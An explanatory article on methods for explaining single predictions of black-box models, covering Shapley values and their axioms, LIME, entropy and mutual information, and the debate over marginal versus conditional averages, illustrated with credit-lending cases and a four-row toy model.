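# Explaining single predictions of black-box models by Shapley values, information theory and past cases

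## What it means to explain one prediction

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave one particular output for one particular input, such as why it rated an applicant a bad credit risk or classified an email as spam. Local explanations are a large part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make automated predictions understandable to the people who build the models, use them or are affected by the results. Three families of methods produce such explanations. The first divides credit for the prediction among the model's inputs, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. The second uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, to identify or measure what the prediction depends on. The third compares the input with other cases, real or invented.

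The model is usually a black box. People can query it but cannot see how it produces its outputs, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it closed. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that lending has examples of both. It describes a person who receives two notices about a proprietary credit score, one with praise for low use of credit and the other with a warning that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. Even if both notices are accurate, without the formula the person cannot tell whether to open another account.

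A model's features are its input variables, such as an applicant's income, a word in a document or a patch of an image. A global explanation describes how the model treats its features in general, while a local explanation covers a single prediction. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin note that a feature can matter greatly to the model overall and hardly at all for one input, or the other way round. People differ in which kind of explanation they need. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM Research imagine a bank where an executive wants assurance that the model is reasonable in most cases, while a rejected applicant wants to know only about their own case.

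Most local explanations are post-hoc, which means they come from a separate method applied after the model is trained. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Chen and colleagues make a good case for the alternative. They used about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, which the American credit-scoring company FICO had released for a public competition. Their model adds up points within ten groups of related features and then combines the groups. It predicted defaults with 73.8% accuracy. On the same prepared data, boosted decision trees, a standard black box, reached 73.2%, and a two-layer neural network reached 73.1%. Most entrants in the competition had built black boxes and explained them afterwards.

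That result covers a table of 23 columns, each of which means something to a loan officer. It does not automatically extend to images or text, where a single pixel or a word's numerical code means very little. A refused applicant also cannot choose the lender's model, so post-hoc methods remain necessary wherever a black box is already in use.

### Three questions about a refused loan

An applicant who asks "why was I refused?" may be asking at least three things. Chen and colleagues built a system that answers each one separately, on real applications.

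A feature attribution assigns each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. For an applicant labelled "Demo 1", whose predicted risk of default was 95.2%, the largest contributions came from the record of late payments (1.973 points) and how long accounts had been open (1.947 points). The model is a sum of points, so Chen and colleagues could read these numbers off directly. A black box has no such sum, and the best-known way of constructing one is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

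An explanation can identify a few features that settle the outcome. For another prediction of high risk, Chen and colleagues give the rule that the external risk score is 63 or less (lower is worse) and card balances are at least 73% of the credit limit. All 700 people in the data who met both conditions received the same prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) treats selecting features in this way as a separate kind of explanation from attribution, and defines it strictly. A sufficient set is a set of features whose values, held fixed, guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. The rule about the 700 people is weaker, since it holds for everyone in the data but could fail for someone new.

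One way to explain a prediction is to show past or constructed cases that resemble the input or contrast with it, along with their outcomes. Chen and colleagues' system lists the five past applicants most like the current one among those who satisfy the same rule. In one list, the model had predicted default for all five, but only four fell seriously behind on payments. This shows a loan officer that the model was wrong about a similar applicant, which a list of weights would not show. A contrasting case, called a counterfactual, is close to the input but gets a different output from the model. For example, the same applicant with lower card balances might be approved. Arya and colleagues assign similar cases to the loan officer, who wants to check a recommendation, and explanations of what would have to change to the applicant, who wants a different one.

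Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer another. Knowing that late payments weighed most, for example, doesn't tell you whether a clean record would have been enough. All three questions are about the model, which is easy to forget when the features have familiar names. Whether late payments cause later defaults is a separate question about borrowers. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of these methods, Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions measure association relative to a chosen reference, and that reading them as causal effects requires assumptions that users rarely state.

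### The four-row example

Real models are too large for anyone to check an explanation against their output on every input, so this example uses a toy model. The model, adapted from Létoffé and colleagues, has two features, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1.

| x1 | x2 | Output | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 | |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the input to explain |

All four rows are equally likely. The prediction in need of an explanation is the output of 1 at (1,1).

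When x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x2. When x1 is 0, x2 moves the output from −1/2 to 3/2. So the model as a whole depends heavily on x2, yet at the input (1,1) changing x2 alone doesn't alter the output. The table describes the model completely, but reasonable people can still disagree about whether x2 deserves any credit for that output or x1 deserves all of it, because they disagree about what "credit" should mean.

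### Entropy and mutual information

The information-theoretic family needs two quantities, and a coin is enough to explain both.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, since the toss can surprise nobody. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten falls between them, at about 0.47 bits: a person can guess heads and will usually be right. The general formula for an outcome Y is

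H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values y and p(y) is the probability of each.

In the four-row example, the output is 1 with probability 1/2, −1/2 with probability 1/4 and 3/2 with probability 1/4. The entropy is therefore ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. This is the average number of yes/no questions needed to identify the output if the first question is "is it 1?" Half the time the answer is yes and no more questions are needed. Otherwise a second question distinguishes −1/2 from 3/2.

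Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a friend with a poor view calls the result, correctly nine times in ten. Before the call the uncertainty is 1 bit. After it, about 0.47 bits remain, because the listener is now in the same position as someone betting on the biased coin. The call carried the difference, roughly 0.53 bits. In symbols,

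I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where X is the call, Y is the toss, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. A friend who always calls correctly supplies the full bit, and one who calls at random supplies nothing.

Chen and colleagues used this quantity, which they called information gain, to prepare their loan data. For each feature, they looked for the cut-off that left the lowest average entropy about who would default. For the external risk score, the cut-offs were 64, 71, 76 and 81, and the model assigned points according to the interval containing the applicant's score.

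Both quantities depend on how likely each input is, which is why the four-row example needs the assumption that its rows are equally likely. Both are also averages over all inputs, whereas a local explanation concerns just one. A method that explains one prediction in bits therefore has to relate these averages to a single input.

### LIME

Many studies compare their methods with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME approximates the black box near one input with a simple linear model, whose coefficients are the explanation. To explain how a classifier labelled a document, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, queries the black box on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits the linear model g, which has a coefficient for each of a few words, by minimising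 the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z, where f is the black box and π(z) is the weight of copy z. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

The method can reveal faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on one that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Its predictions relied partly on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

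LIME's weak point is how it defines a prediction's "neighbourhood". Molnar observes in the textbook chapter *LIME* that, for tabular data, the Python software sets the neighbourhood's width at 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, for no evident reason, and that a different width sometimes reverses the explanation. Repeating the random sampling can also change the result. Explanations also vary between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. They think it is usually a mistake to ask which method is right, since each defines importance differently. That seems correct about the definitions, but it leaves open whether a given explanation is true by its own method's definition.

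### Fidelity and usefulness

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes the model. Some authors call it faithfulness or correctness. Usefulness is how much seeing the explanation measurably improves a person's understanding or decisions. It has to be measured because people can like an explanation and feel they understand it without doing anything better as a result.

Fidelity is a matter of degree. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, so LIME's explanations are meant to be accurate only near the input. Chen and colleagues point out that an explanation can give the same predictions as a model and still misdescribe its calculations. For example, if a model uses an applicant's age, and age and length of credit history rise together in the data, a rule that mentions only credit history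 might match the model on every applicant on record.

An explanation can be faithful but useless. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) sets out what European data protection law requires in such a case. The company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data were used and how. Handing over the algorithm would be perfectly faithful, but it is not enough because the algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it might be appropriate to give a counterfactual explanation, telling the customer how far different data would have led to a different result.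 The Court was interpreting a legal duty and did not test anyone's understanding, but the same difficulty arises with models far simpler than a credit algorithm. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that when thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users can't be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight.

The reverse can also happen. Arya and colleagues describe a method called TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions), which trains a model on past loan officers' decisions and the reasons they wrote down. For a new applicant, the model returns a decision and a reason in the officers' own language. Suppose the model has picked up a pattern in postcodes and rejects an applicant largely because of it, but gives the reason "too many recent late payments". The late payments are real, and officers are supposed to look for them under the bank's policy.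 An officer who checks them may well make a sounder decision more quickly. But the reason is false as an account of what moved the model, and an auditor who relied on such reasons to check for discrimination by postcode would find none. TED learns its reasons from what officers wrote, so a close match with the officers' reasons does not show that they reflect what produced the model's decision.

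## The Shapley value as a division of credit among features

A cooperative game is a mathematical description of people who earn something together and have to divide it. Suppose the owner of a workshop can employ two workers. Each worker makes goods worth €100 a day in the workshop and nothing anywhere else, and the owner makes nothing alone. Game theorists call these people players and any group of them a coalition, including the full group and the empty one. The value function v(S) is the amount the members of coalition S can earn without the others. Here v is 100 for the owner and either worker, 200 for all three people and 0 for every other coalition.

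A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in v when that player joins, which depends on who is already there. The owner adds nothing to an empty workshop, €100 if one worker is waiting and €200 if both are. A worker adds €100 after the owner has arrived and nothing before. If everyone received their marginal contribution on arrival, the payments would always add up to €200, but each person's share would depend on the order of arrival. Shapley averaged these contributions over all possible orders. The owner is equally likely to arrive first, second or third, and so gets (0 + 100 + 200)/3 = €100. Each worker arrives after the owner half the time and so gets €50.

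For a set N of n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one. |S| is the number of players in S, S ∪ {i} is S with i added, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the fraction of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since those members can arrive in |S|! orders and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

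### Four axioms and one solution

Averaging over orders sounds fair, but so do other rules. The case for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to v(N), the value of the full coalition.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
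- Additivity: if two games have the same players, each player's share in the sum of the games is the sum of their shares in each.

Shapley listed three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reproduces in its *Shapley value* entry, because his version of efficiency also covered null players. The null player axiom is easy to leave out. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, list only efficiency, symmetry and additivity as the axioms that determine the Shapley value, and treat the null player's zero share as a further property. But equal division also satisfies those three axioms, and it would give €50 of the workshop's €200 to a third worker who never did anything.

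To see why the four axioms leave only one rule, start with very simple games. In each, some coalition T earns a fixed amount m once all its members are present, and nobody earns anything otherwise. Players outside T are null and get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share must be m/|T|. Every game is a sum of simple games like this, one for each non-empty coalition. The amount m(T) is v(T) minus the amounts already counted for the smaller coalitions inside T. Additivity then fixes the shares in the whole game:

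φᵢ(v) = Σ m(T)/|T|, where the sum runs over every coalition T that contains i.

The workshop game is the sum of two simple games, one for each worker, in which that worker and the owner together earn €100. Splitting each €100 equally gives €100 to the owner and €50 to each worker, as before. This second formula always agrees with the average over orders.

### From games to predictions

Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the value as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects in a game. To explain a prediction, we instead use it to divide a known output among the model's features. The features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace the use of Shapley values for features back to Lipovetsky and Conklin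 (2001), who used them in linear regression to divide the variance explained by the whole model.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the Shapley value to single predictions to fix a fault in methods that hide one feature at a time. Take a model that outputs 1 if either of two yes/no features is 1, and an input where both are. Hiding either feature leaves the output at 1, so these methods assign no importance to either. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead hid every subset of features in turn and averaged the model's output over all possible values of the hidden ones. In this example, the average output is 3/4 when both features are hidden and 1 when either or both are known. The two features share the rise of 1/4 equally, so each gets 1/8.

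They started by breaking the prediction into contributions from every group of features, the amounts m(T) above, rather than by averaging over orders. They split each contribution equally among the group's members, on the grounds that the interaction wouldn't exist without all of them, and then proved that the result is the Shapley value.

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick reached the same formula from the study of voting power. A state with many votes in the American electoral college may have less influence on the result than a smaller swing state, and a feature's influence likewise depends on the other features. They also showed that testing one feature at a time can reveal little. In a dataset on personal income, they replaced single features with random values and checked whether the model's classification changed. For more than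 half of the 19,537 people, no single feature had any influence.

Datta and colleagues also changed the axioms. Young had proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's share must be at least as large too. Young's theorem does not assume additivity or a separate null player axiom.

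SHAP came a year later, when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same form. Each explanation is a sum

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the feature's score and φ₀ is the starting value with no features present. They asked for three properties:

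- Local accuracy: for the input being explained, φ₀ plus the scores of the features present equals the model's output. This is efficiency under another name.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input, such as a word that isn't in the document, gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. This is Young's monotonicity.

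Lundberg and Lee stated that only Shapley scores have all three properties and that LIME, with its usual settings, violates local accuracy, consistency or both. They left out symmetry because they believed that consistency implied it.

The three properties do not determine the Shapley scores without symmetry. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample that fixes one order of the features and gives each its marginal contribution in that order, with no averaging. The resulting scores have all three properties but can treat interchangeable features differently. If v is 0 with no features, 1 with either of two features and 3 with both, the fixed order gives one feature 2 and the other 1, while the Shapley value gives each 3/2. Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley scores are the only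 solution when symmetry is added and both symmetry and consistency are restricted to the features present in the input. The error affects the argument that three properties are enough to justify SHAP scores, but not the scores themselves, which were already symmetric.

### The scores in the four-row example

To find v for each set of known features at the input (1,1), average the output over the rows that match their values. With no features known, all four rows count, and the average is (−1/2 + 3/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4. With x1 known to be 1, the two remaining rows both have the output 1. With x2 known to be 1, the remaining outputs are 3/2 and 1, which average 5/4. With both known, the output is 1. (A game needs v to be zero for the empty coalition, so strictly 3/4 should come off every value, but this doesn't affect the marginal contributions.)

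Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

The Shapley scores are 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. Their sum equals the prediction (1) minus the average output (3/4), as efficiency requires.

Oddly, x1 gets no credit although it guarantees the output by itself, and x2 gets all the credit although it cannot change the output alone. The arithmetic is correct. x1 is not a null player, but its score is zero because it adds 1/4 in one order and subtracts 1/4 in the other. Létoffé and colleagues regard such scores as misleading. The treatment of unknown features doesn't easily explain the result, because the features here are independent, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two usual ways of averaging over unknown features agree in that case.

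### The axioms as demands on an explanation

Shapley's axioms describe how to divide earnings fairly, which doesn't settle whether an explanation should satisfy them. Jialai She (2025) complains in *Beyond Additivity* that people who use the scores rarely check this.

Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Štrumbelj and Kononenko like this property because it puts scores on a common scale, which makes them easier to compare across inputs and models. It also means that the scores explain only how a prediction differs from the average. In the four-row example, they explain why the output is 1 rather than 3/4, but no row has an output of 3/4. Kumar and colleagues point out that this can happen with any model, so the "expected" output may not be one that a person would expect. A refused applicant would probably rather have a comparison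 with someone who was approved than with the average.

*Feature Importance* (2023), a critique of Shapley values in statistics, raises a more basic objection by questioning why importance should add up at all when features interact. In an example that She discusses for whole models, a coalition is worth only as much as its best member. If one feature is worth 10 alone and another is worth 9 alone, the two are worth 10 together, and their Shapley scores are 5.5 and 4.5. These scores add up to 10, but they match neither what each feature achieves alone (10 and 9) nor what would be lost by removing it (1 and 0).

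Symmetry is hard to reject for someone who knows only the value function, but people who know where the features came from might reject it. Suppose a model uses both an applicant's missed payments and a credit score computed from them. Frye and colleagues, whose proposal Kumar and colleagues discuss, would average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. The missed payments could then receive credit that symmetry would split between the two features. Kumar and colleagues reply that each feature's share of the credit then depends on how much the user knows about causes. That is a real drawback, though ignoring a known cause also has drawbacks.

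The null player axiom, which gives no credit to a feature that never makes a difference, seems the safest of the four. The converse doesn't hold, as x1 shows, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a feature never makes a difference. Whether a feature is null also depends on the value function, because a feature that the model doesn't use may still carry information about one that it does.

Symmetry and the null player axiom also make sense for explanations that select features without scoring them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a comparison of methods that withhold features, finds that selection methods satisfy close counterparts of both. They don't seem to satisfy any counterpart of efficiency or additivity, and the properties they do have aren't enough to single out one method. The uniqueness of the Shapley value therefore holds only among methods that divide a number among the features,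 so it isn't a reason to choose such a method over one that selects features.

Additivity is the hardest axiom to motivate. For explanations, it means that a feature's score for the sum of two models must equal the sum of its scores for each model, and few people need to explain the sum of two models. Štrumbelj and Kononenko say what the other three axioms mean for an explanation, but not this one. Datta and colleagues write that it "makes little intuitive sense", because multiplying the quantity under study by a constant would multiply every feature's influence by the same constant. That example is not very convincing, because if a model's output changes from euros to cents, it seems right that the scores should grow a hundredfold, and efficiency already requires their total to do so.

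Additivity is useful in practice for random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, because a programmer can compute the Shapley values for each tree and average them. But this doesn't matter to an applicant who gets a decision from the forest and has no interest in the individual trees.

Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that satisfies all the axioms except additivity. It gives null features nothing and divides the total equally among the rest. In the four-row example, each feature would get 1/8. In a linear model, every feature whose value differs from its average would get the same score whatever its coefficient, which is useless as an explanation. If the features are independent, the Shapley score of such a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is what most people would want.

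The Shapley value doesn't behave this well for all models. Kumar and colleagues consider one that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Unless every feature is known, the expected output is zero, so the Shapley value divides the product equally. For the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/2. Yet adding 1 to the first feature would raise the output to 1.1, while adding 1 to the second would raise it to 11. Equal credit is defensible, since doubling either feature doubles the product, but it doesn't show which feature would change the output more if increased by the same amount.

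Young's theorem offers a better defence of the Shapley value. Datta and colleagues imagine someone who receives reports on two loan applications. If gender had a consistently larger effect on one decision than on the other, its score should be larger in that report. This requirement, monotonicity, is more natural than additivity because people do make such comparisons. But Young's three axioms still lead to the Shapley value, which is additive, so anyone who objects to additivity must give up one of the three, and efficiency is the most doubtful.

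Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, weakens the objection in another way. The axioms single out the Shapley value of a game even if they apply only to games built by adding and subtracting its subgames, in which only some of the players can contribute. Justifying the Shapley value for a prediction therefore doesn't require considering a second model, but it does require accepting additivity for combinations of games that exist only for the proof.

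### The Banzhaf value and credit for pairs

Datta and colleagues describe the Shapley value as one of a family of rules that average a player's marginal contributions over randomly chosen coalitions. The rules differ in how they choose. For the Shapley value, first pick a size from 0 to n − 1, with every size equally likely, and then pick a coalition of that size from the other players. The Banzhaf value, another measure of voting power, tosses a fair coin for each of the other players to decide whether they are in. All 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions are then equally likely, and the formula is

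βᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

with the sum over the same coalitions as before. In a vote, this is the fraction of coalitions of the other voters in which i's vote decides the result.

The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity, but not efficiency. Suppose v is 1 when all ten of a model's features are known and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/10. Adding a feature changes v for only one of the 512 coalitions of the others, so its Banzhaf value is 1/512, and the ten values together account for about 2% of the output. That might be acceptable for ranking the features, but not for accounting for the whole prediction. With two features, both rules give each coalition a weight of 1/2, so the Banzhaf scores in the four-row example are also 0 and 1/4.

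A different response is to credit pairs of features as well as single ones. The interaction between two features is what the pair adds minus the sum of what each adds alone. In the four-row example, x1 alone adds 1/4, x2 alone adds 1/2 and the pair adds 1/4, so the interaction is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/2. The Shapley value gives each feature half of this, or −1/4, which reduces x1's credit from 1/4 to 0 and x2's from 1/2 to 1/4.

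An interaction index reports the −1/2 separately. Borgonovo and colleagues discuss two, the Shapley–Taylor index and the Shapley–Owen value. If the Shapley–Taylor index covers single features and pairs, it gives 1/4 for x1, 1/2 for x2 and −1/2 for the pair, which add up to the 1/4 to be explained. The Shapley–Owen value keeps the ordinary Shapley scores for single features and adds a score for the interaction, giving 0, 1/4 and −1/2, which add up to −1/4 instead. Both show that the two features interact, which the scores 0 and 1/4 alone do not. The drawback is that explanations can become long, because the 23 columns of the loan data form 253 pairs and interactions can also involve three or more features.

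## What it means for a feature to be absent

To compute Shapley scores, we need the model's output when only some features are known, and most models can't provide that. If income is left blank, a credit model will either fail or treat the blank as a number, so something has to replace the missing value. The value function v determines the replacement. Shapley's axioms don't help us choose v, because they apply only once it has been chosen.

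Let f be the model, x the input to explain, S the set of known features and R the set of remaining ones. X is an input drawn at random from the data, and E means the average over such draws. There are three main choices:

- Fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R). The unknown features take their values from one chosen input b, such as a typical applicant or a black image.
- Marginal average: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The unknown features take their values from randomly drawn inputs, whatever the known values are.
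- Conditional average: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average covers only inputs that share the known values.

Many papers call the marginal average "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional average "observational" or "on-manifold".

The two averages agree when the features are independent, as in the four-row example, where both give 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. A fixed baseline can give something quite different. These are the scores for the same prediction at (1,1) with each row of the table as the baseline:

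| Baseline (x1, x2) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0,1) | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

The last row always matches the marginal scores, because taking the marginal average is equivalent to drawing the baseline at random from the data. Even the sign of x1's score depends on the baseline. Compared with (0,0), the output has risen from −1/2 to 1, and x1 gets a positive score for part of the rise. Compared with (0,1), the output has fallen from 3/2 to 1, and x1 gets a negative score for the whole fall. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, warn of this problem in models of weather and climate, where scientists often want to know the size and direction of an effect.

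Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. A lender could choose a baseline with the same age as the refused applicant, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. They also prove a uniqueness result for baseline scores, using axioms about the model f instead of v. Besides the familiar axioms, the result requires that the scores don't depend on units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, and that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its score. They concede that sometimes no baseline is compelling.

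### A copied feature

The two averages differ when features are related. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but x2 always equals x1 in the data. Both are 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, and the input to explain is (1,1).

The average output is 1/2 when neither feature is known and 1 when x1 or both features are known. The marginal and conditional averages give different values of v only when x2 alone is known. The marginal average draws x1 at random regardless of x2, which gives 1/2. The conditional average uses only inputs where x2 is 1, and x1 is also 1 in those inputs, so it gives 1.

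| Value function | v with only x2 known | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under the conditional average, x2 gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. This is consistent with the null player axiom, because learning the value of x2 raises v from 1/2 to 1.

### The case for marginal averages

The example comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which argues that the conditional scores are wrong. Its premise is that an explanation should describe how a program's inputs cause its output. These inputs are distinct from the facts they record, since a clerk can type a different income into a credit model without changing what the applicant earns. Changing one input also leaves the others as they were. To measure the effect of setting the features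 in S, we should therefore use the marginal average, which lets the other features vary as they normally do, without adjusting them to fit the values in S.

Lundberg and Lee defined v by the conditional average and used the marginal average as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues say that the marginal average was the right quantity, which would mean that SHAP's definition was wrong but its software was sound. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to "improve" the approximation.

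Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar view of conditional averages through an axiom they call Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature that f doesn't use. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients that used only three of the ten features, but the conditional average gave the other seven non-zero scores too. They worry that in a fairness audit, such a score could wrongly suggest that a lender's model responds to a sensitive feature the lender had left out.

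Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, but the results add little to the argument. They took the correct score of a feature to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, and found that marginal scores came closer to this than conditional ones. For a linear model, the marginal average gives exactly this formula, so they had already assumed that marginal scores are correct, which is the point in dispute.

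### The case for conditional averages

To compute the marginal score of x2 in the copied-feature example, we have to query the model at (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur. This doesn't matter for a model that simple. But suppose the model outputs 100 at (1,0) and still outputs x1 everywhere else. Its output is unchanged on every input that can occur, but the marginal scores explaining its prediction of 1 are now 25.25 for x1 and −24.75 for x2, while the conditional scores are still 1/4 each.

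Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) base their argument in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* on this weakness. Marginal averages combine values from different inputs, and when features are related, many of the combinations are unrealistic. A model learns from realistic inputs, so its output on unrealistic ones may be arbitrary. Two models that agree on all real data can therefore get different explanations. Frye and colleagues conclude that an explanation should depend only on how the model behaves on realistic data. Someone can also make scores based on unrealistic inputs look harmless, because a model can behave differently on those inputs than on real ones.

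Frye and colleagues' clearest experiment is about detecting outliers. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the rest, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector, an isolation forest, classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. Marginal scores failed a quarter of the time with very little noise and two-thirds of the time with the most noise, while conditional scores failed far less often. This is good evidence that combined inputs can mislead. However, they judged explanations by what makes a point unusual in the data, and a detector could in principle classify the point correctly on some other basis.

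As Janzing and colleagues could reply, the program accepts (1,0) as input even if no applicant has those values, and an output of 100 there is a real fact about the program. But that fact is of little use to a refused applicant.

### The cost of conditional averages

The marginal average needs only a set of past inputs and the ability to query the model. The conditional average also requires knowing how the features depend on each other, which the raw data may not show. Suppose an applicant's exact income, card balance and other values each appear nowhere else in the data. Knowing any one of them then leaves only this applicant to average over. The first feature added moves v all the way to the final prediction, the others add nothing, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data made the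 scores of all ten features identical. They then tried counting patients with similar values as matches, but the scores depended on how similar the patients had to be.

Frye and colleagues propose two ways to learn the conditional average. One trains a generative model to fill in the unknown features realistically. The other trains a model to predict the black box's output from the known features alone. They could compare the results with the best possible error on survey data about drug use, because it had only ten yes/no features. The second method had a mean squared error of 0.0441, close to the best possible 0.0436, while filling in values at random gave 0.0634. They could not make this comparison on larger datasets. Anyone who uses either method must trust another learned model as well as the black box, and the scores may also contain sampling error.

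Conditional scores also mix facts about the data with facts about the model. Frye and colleagues show that as a model approaches perfect accuracy, its conditional scores increasingly describe how well each feature predicts the true outcome. They consider this an advantage, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know how a particular model works, because two accurate models that use different features would get much the same explanation.

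### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither average is right in general. They describe marginal scores as true to the model and conditional scores as true to the data.

They illustrate the first aim with loans from the website LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and set them to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because their model was linear in the log-odds of default, so a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. Changing one fact about a real applicant's finances is also harder than changing one input to the model.

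Chen, Janizek and colleagues illustrate the second aim with a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to drugs. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. Their model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a group of related ones and ignore the others. Conditional scores spread credit across the group and so recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. But marginal scores did about as well when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight across related genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional averages had taken six hours.

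The conditional average can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Kumar and colleagues point out that we could define the same function without that feature, which makes it doubtful that the feature is an input at all. Including it can also change the other features' scores. In the copied-feature example, leaving out x2 raises x1's score from 1/4 to 1/2. Chen, Janizek and colleagues saw the same effect in a model of five-year mortality that didn't use body mass index. Including the index in the explanation gave it credit and reduced the other features' scores. They note that such credit could reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature, although a simple check of correlations could do so too.

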